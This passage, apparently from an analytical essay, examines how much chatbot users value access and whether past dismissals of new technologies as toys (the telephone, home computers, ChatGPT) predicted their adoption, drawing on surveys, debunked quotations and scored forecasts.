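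Zhao and colleagues blocked AI assistants for two weeks in a much larger study, but they mainly measured the effects on social life. A good test would combine that study's size and random assignment with a measure of finished work, and would run long enough for postponed tasks to come due.

### What chatbot users want in return

Price experiments can reach many more people. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked American adults who use generative AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $500. The median price was $3.39 in July 2025 and $11.48 in March 2026. In a smaller survey in December 2024, it was 52 cents.

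In March 2026, half of chatbot users would have given up every chatbot for a month for less than the price of a modest lunch. The median Facebook user wanted more than three times as much to give up Facebook in 2017. But the average price for chatbots was $124.50, because a minority valued them very highly. Twelve percent refused even $500. The researchers capped every price at $500, so that 12 percent accounts for about $60 of the average, or nearly half. Perhaps one user in eight would already find chatbots hard to give up, while most of the rest could do so easily.

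Multiplying the average price by the number of users and by twelve months gives an estimate of the yearly benefit to consumers beyond what they pay.

| Estimate for the United States | Users | Average monthly price | Yearly consumer benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 82 million | $98 | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | 99 million | $98 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | 115 million | $124.50 | $172 billion |

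The first row comes from slides by Collis. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article in which he and Brynjolfsson compared the $97 billion with about $7 billion in American revenue for the main AI companies. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the benefit at $183 billion in July 2026, and reports that the average price had fallen slightly since March. The number of users must therefore have passed 122 million, and the recent growth came from more people using the technology, not from deeper attachment to it.

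These totals depend on hypothetical answers from people who take online surveys. They could be too low because of the $500 limit, or too high because people who leave a service sometimes miss it less than they expected. The surveys also asked what people would want for giving up chatbots while everyone else kept them. One of the Korean diarists had once considered using a chatbot cheating, but now thought that anyone who refused was "the only one losing out". If people ask for more partly because they fear falling behind classmates or colleagues, they would ask for less if everyone lost access together, as the students did with TikTok. Asking Bursztyn's pair of questions about chatbots would test this.

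The March 2026 survey also asked what people used AI for, which allows a comparison of trivial and serious uses. People who used it for "self-expression", which covered chitchat, relationships, games and roleplay, were about 4 percentage points less likely to accept a given offer than similar people who did not. The difference was 7 points for seeking information, 6 for technical help and 5 for practical guidance, and there was no clear difference for writing or making images. The self-expression result is the least certain of the four, but it does not suggest that people who chat and play with chatbots would find them easier to give up. How often someone used AI mattered far more than any of these purposes.

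### Trivial uses, serious uses and substitutes

In these cases, how much people missed a use depended less on whether it was trivial than on whether they could replace it. New Yorkers in 1945 could get war news from the radio, but not their favourite gossip columnist. European students could find amusement without Twitter, but could not easily reach their friends without WhatsApp. Americans put the highest price on search engines, a serious use with no close substitute. Users who grieved for GPT-4o and Replika could get another model to do the same jobs, but it was not the companion they knew.

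People who lose access to a chatbot can still turn to friends for company or search for a spreadsheet formula, but these alternatives are slower. Most users apparently value avoiding that inconvenience at about $11 a month. This value will rise if people forget how to do the work themselves or employers stop keeping staff who can, and serious uses would then account for most of the increase.

None of these studies recorded how people first used the technology, so they don't show whether those who began with play became more or less dependent on it. Researchers could extend the Stanford surveys to find out fairly cheaply. They would need to ask new users what they did with a chatbot in their first month, then offer them money two years later to give it up, recording a value of zero for anyone who had already stopped.

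## The record of past forecasts and dismissals

Several of the best-known quotations from experts who mocked new technologies are false or misleading, and most of the genuine ones have little to do with frivolity. Defenders of newer technologies often cite these quotations as proof of the underestimation claim, that people who dismiss a technology as frivolous systematically underestimate it.

### Famous dismissals

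The most popular example is an 1876 memo in which a committee at Western Union, the American telegraph company, supposedly called the telephone "hardly more than a toy" and advised against paying $100,000 for Bell's patent. Wondermark, which builds on research by Phil Lapsley, found no trace of the memo in newspapers from 1876 to 1900 or in any document up to 1950. It seems to have first appeared in print in 1968, in an engineering journal, after Richard Levine combined two versions that Boston-area engineers had been sharing. The supposed recipient, Chauncey Depew, was a railway lawyer who never ran Western Union. People still repeat the story, and *This 'telephone' device is of no value* (2019), on the website of the Spanish university UPF, presents a version of the memo as fact.

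Depew turned down a chance to invest in the telephone. In a 1924 memoir, almost fifty years later, he recalled that William Orton, Western Union's president, had told him it was nothing but a toy. He also recalled Orton saying that if the device had any value, Western Union would take the business away from Bell, because it controlled a rival patent. Western Union began making its own telephones the year after that conversation. Orton also hated Bell's main backer, Gardiner Hubbard, who had lobbied for a government telegraph service. If Depew remembered correctly, Orton called the telephone a toy to keep money away from a competitor, so the remark is poor evidence of what he believed. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* repeats a similar line about an "electrical toy" without confirming it.

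One genuine dismissal came from Elisha Gray, a professional inventor working on the same device as Bell. Hounshell (1981), in *Two Paths to the Telephone*, quotes a letter of October 1875 in which Gray wrote that a talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present", because telegraph companies could do more business over a line with their existing methods. Popular Science Monthly quotes a later letter, evidently also Gray's, that calls Bell's invention a beautiful "scientific toy". He meant that it interested scientists but would not make money. He cannot have been objecting to gossip on the telephone, because nobody was using it for that yet. Later in October 1875, Gray worked out how to build a telephone after watching two boys play with tin cans joined by a string.

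William Preece, the British Post Office's electrician, told a parliamentary committee in 1879 that he did not expect the public to adopt the telephone widely. According to Futility Closet's *Hello?* (2009), he thought Americans needed it more because Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. His forecast was about spread, and he based it on the existence of a cheap substitute. Britons took up the telephone more slowly than Americans, but Preece was wrong in the long run.

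Ken Olsen, who ran the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), supposedly said in 1977 that nobody had any reason to have a computer at home. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, found no record of the remark from 1977. He traced it to a 1984 collection of experts' mistakes, whose compilers got it from David Ahl, a former DEC employee. Ahl had proposed that DEC sell personal computers, and the plan failed without Olsen's support. O'Toole (2017) later added citations from the magazine *Creative Computing*, but Ahl founded that magazine, so they may not be independent of his account.

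Snopes accepts that Olsen said something like this but argues that he meant a central computer that would run the whole household, down to the contents of the refrigerator. Olsen recalled in 2000 that his wife had played Scrabble at home on a DEC machine. By then he had an obvious interest in having his remark interpreted this way, but the interpretation fits what people in the 1970s imagined a home computer would be.

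A 1983 remark in *Business Week* may be a better example of Olsen's misjudgement, though O'Toole had found it only in a search extract. Olsen predicted that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business" because users wanted to share files. He was wrong because office networks soon let them do that. His objection had nothing to do with games.

Thomas Watson of IBM probably never said that the world needed only five computers. The IEEE Computer Society's *Thomas J. Watson, Sr* calls the remark "probably apocryphal", and Michal Brennek's *Watson Jr* traces it to a 1953 shareholders' meeting, where Watson's son said that IBM had expected orders for five of a new machine and had received 18. According to Ed Bott's *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (2005), the USA Today journalist Kevin Maney checked about six famous technology quotations and found only one genuine.

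Even a complete set of genuine quotations dismissing new technologies would not establish that people tend to underestimate them, because people collect these quotations for being wrong. Dismissals that proved right, such as critics' doubts about 3D television, are rarely collected.

### Pool's collection of telephone forecasts

For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gathered 186 predictions about the telephone, both successful and unsuccessful, made over 65 years beginning in 1876. According to *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002), he sorted them by whether they concerned how people would use the telephone, how society would change as a result, both, or neither.

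Pool found that the best forecasters considered the technology and the market together. Bell did this in an 1878 letter to investors, where he described wires running from homes, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them, and compared the system to gas and water mains. The forecasts that telephones would defeat crime were much worse, and they came from journalists and reformers rather than telephone engineers or police experts.

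However, combining technical and commercial analysis does not guarantee a good forecast. Gray understood the technology at least as well as Bell and had thought about who would pay for it, but he made the mistake of considering only his existing customers, the telegraph companies. Pool also already knew which forecasts had come true when he looked for what the best ones had in common. Testing the method would require counting how many of the bad forecasters had used it too.

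Book and Frontani applied Pool's categories to 244 predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995. They did not grade the predictions, most of which were too vague to grade, but a few contained numbers. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT guessed that a billion people would be online by 2000, while in 1994 Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, said 300 million. The actual number was around 400 million, so Cerf's figure was somewhat low and Negroponte's was more than double. An engineer, Bob Smith, predicted dependence, telling *Wired* that by 2015 life without the network would be like life without electricity. That was close to the truth in rich countries.

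### Are forecasters usually too optimistic?

The best-known scoring of technology forecasts is of *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that judges rated about 80 percent of the computing and communications forecasts as correct, but less than about half in every other field. He thinks computing was easier to forecast because in 1967 its capabilities were already rising steadily and its costs were falling.

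In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) explains that eight experts rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent did. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the best, and human hibernation was among the worst. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the list, so Muehlhauser considers them hugely overconfident. Even in computing, their success rate was only 80 percent.

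A list of expected innovations leaves out the ones its compilers failed to imagine. In *Asking the wrong questions*, Benedict Evans describes a 1964 survey of experts by the research organisation RAND. The experts were too optimistic about automatic doctors and household robots, which they expected by 1990, yet they thought that sending a newspaper to people's homes by fax might take until 2020. They did not mention the internet or mobile phones.

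Forecasters have also done worse at predicting what a technology will do to people than at predicting its arrival. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes the historian Jill Lepore, who found that most of the machines predicted in a set of forecasts from 1968 now exist, but that their consequences were wildly different from those people expected. J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs correctly predicted that networks would carry pictures and text as well as voices, but admitted he could not guess what this would do to the world.

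In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, Odlyzko accepts the general impression that forecasts are far too optimistic, but lists exceptions that surprised almost everyone, including railways, cars, computers and mobile phones. He does not measure how optimistic forecasts are, but Albright's scores and Funk's count of "breakthrough technologies" with disappointing sales also suggest that forecasts are too optimistic.

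*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) provides the most direct comparison of doubters with enthusiasts. Wise checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change, which counts against the idea that doubters are especially likely to be wrong. But the comparison covers doubts of every kind, and probably few of the forecasters were thinking of trivial uses such as gossip or games.

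### People who doubted chatbots

On December 7, 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, the writer and game designer Ian Bogost published an article in *The Atlantic* that told readers to treat it "like a toy, not a tool". New Savanna's *Ian Bogost on ChatGPT* (2022) quotes his reason, which was that he saw language models as instruments for playing with text, as a synthesiser plays sounds, rather than as sources of knowledge. He found the play interesting but objected to people trusting the answers.

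Other critics had the same worry. Vice's *Everybody Please Calm Down About ChatGPT* quotes moderators of a question-and-answer site who considered ChatGPT's answers harmful because they were often wrong but looked right. That December, even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important yet.

Bogost's advice was therefore reasonable for the ChatGPT of December 2022, and he was not forecasting how many people would use chatbots later. A sceptic quoted in Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* did predict that a language model reliable enough to run millions of homes was "a long, long way away". Amazon began offering a version of its Alexa home assistant built on language models in 2025, a little over two years later. The reliability of such assistants is still debatable, but the sceptic probably expected a longer wait.

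Doubts about ChatGPT's spread appeared in the summer of 2023. *Has the ChatGPT bubble burst?* (Gordon, 2023) reported the first fall in visits to its website, a drop of about 10 percent in June that coincided with the start of the school holidays. The number of individual visitors fell by 5.7 percent, according to *ChatGPT suddenly 'isn't booming anymore,' Google A.I. researcher says* (Pastis, 2023). Similarweb suggested that the novelty might have worn off, according to Gizmodo. Visits fell by about 10 percent again in July and by about 3 percent in August (IBTimes UK, *ChatGPT traffic falls for the third month in a row, data shows*).

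Similarweb's suggestion comes close to dismissing ChatGPT as trivial, since it implies that people had come out of curiosity and were leaving. Falling use was a reasonable sign to rely on, because a collapse in use gave early warning of the end of Clubhouse and Sora. But those collapses were much larger. ChatGPT's three monthly falls add up to about a fifth, whereas Clubhouse's monthly downloads fell by about 90 percent in two months. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and has about 1.2 billion now. Anyone who concluded from the summer figures that chatbots were a fad was badly wrong about how widely they would spread.

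Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, asked in August 2023 whether generative AI might turn out to be a "dud". He pointed to persistent errors and to revenues that were small relative to the companies' valuations. More than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, so he was too pessimistic about demand. Language models still make errors, but these put off fewer customers than he expected.

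In the following table, "spread" and "depth" refer to what each doubter's remark implied, whether or not the doubter spelled it out.

| Doubter | Main reason | How the doubt turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Gray, 1875 | A line earned more from telegrams | Wrong about spread and depth |
| Preece, 1879 | Messengers were plentiful | Wrong about spread |
| Olsen, 1983 | Office users needed to share files | Wrong about spread |
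| Bogost, 2022 | Answers were unreliable | Fair at the time, and not a forecast |
| Similarweb, 2023 | Novelty might be fading | Wrong about spread |
| Marcus, 2023 | Errors and low revenue | Wrong about spread, less clearly about depth |

Only Similarweb's reason had much to do with trivial use. The others doubted that the technology worked well enough or thought that people had something better. Clifford Stoll, who doubted the internet in 1995, also gave mostly practical reasons. However, these are prominent people whose words survived. The many users who told a friend that ChatGPT was a silly toy left no dated record to score.

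The doubts hold up better if they concern the depth of adoption. In the Stanford price surveys, the typical American chatbot user would accept a fairly small payment to give up all chatbots for a month. By that measure, a sceptic who said in 2023 that most people would try chatbots without coming to need them would be roughly right so far.

### People who expected rapid change

Enthusiasts made equally confident forecasts, and some of them have come due.

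| Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Bill Gates: within 18 months, chatbots would be teachers' aides that give feedback on writing | Right about what they could do, but schools adopted them unevenly |
| July 2023 | Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI: most outsourced programmers in India would lose their jobs within a year or two | Wrong |
| October 2023 | Gartner: more than 80 percent of enterprises would have used generative AI by 2026 | About right for large companies, probably much too high for all firms |
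| February 2024 | Gartner: the volume of traditional searches would fall 25 percent by 2026 | Probably wrong |

India's technology industry still employed more than five million people in 2025. Google, which has an interest in the matter, reported in May 2025 that total searches were still growing.

Gartner's 80 percent figure is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as an enterprise. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 79 percent of respondents said their organisations regularly used generative AI. Eurostat found that only 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used any kind of AI that year. Both figures will have risen since. Gartner would also count a firm that had used a model only once.

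The enthusiasts were better at predicting what chatbots could do and how many people would try them than how quickly employers and customers would drop their habits. Their errors and the sceptics' errors partly cancel out, which should not happen if the underestimation claim is true. But four forecasts by people with a stake in AI are too few to establish a rate.

One set of forecasts from 2022 seriously underestimated progress in AI capability. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, asked for the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with strong records in earlier contests gave it 2.3 percent, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Most of these forecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, and they were not dismissing AI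 because of its trivial uses. Their error suggests that people can be too pessimistic about AI for reasons unconnected with frivolity.

### Slow diffusion and its critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, take AI very seriously but doubt that it will transform society quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet. They distinguish three stages: the invention of better models, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Progress can be fast at one stage and slow at the next. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

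"AI as Normal Technology" answers people who cite ChatGPT's growth by distinguishing how many people use a technology from how much they use it. About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted only between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts much faster change, objected in July 2025 that professionals were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise.

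Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a guide to their essay that September. They stressed that "normal" does not mean unimportant, and that giving hundreds of millions of people a feature does not mean they use it. Their example was ChatGPT's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Altman had said in August that fewer than 1 percent of free users had been using them on a given day. That figure rose to 7 percent within days of GPT-5's release, when ChatGPT began choosing the model for the user. The increase also supports their critics, because a product change removed part of the delay without users having to learn a new habit.

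Twenty months of evidence is too little to settle a claim about decades. The share of American working hours in which people used generative AI had grown to 5.7 percent by August 2025, but that is not a transformation. Programming has moved much faster, and many programmers now hand whole tasks to an AI agent. But programmers can choose their own tools and test the results at once, so their field may be a poor guide to hospitals or courts.

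### What experts expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of several hundred computer scientists, economists, industry staff and other specialists who regularly answer questions about AI. In results published in late 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist 18 percent of American working hours in 2030, up from 4.1 percent in November 2024. If the share kept rising at its pace in the nine months to August 2025, it would reach about 17 percent by the end of 2030. The median expert therefore expected growth to continue at about its recent pace, without much of the acceleration that enthusiasts predict or the stall that sceptics predict.

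The panel also forecast what share of American adults would report using AI at least once a day for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships, a use that critics often mock. The median forecast was 15 percent by 2030 and 30 percent by 2040, up from about 6 percent. These experts expected companionship use to last, but they expected AI's share of working hours to grow faster, more than fourfold by 2030 compared with two and a half times for daily companionship.

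The companionship forecast will be hard to score because survey answers depend heavily on wording, as they did with teenagers, and because a daily habit can be anything from a goodnight message to several hours of roleplay.
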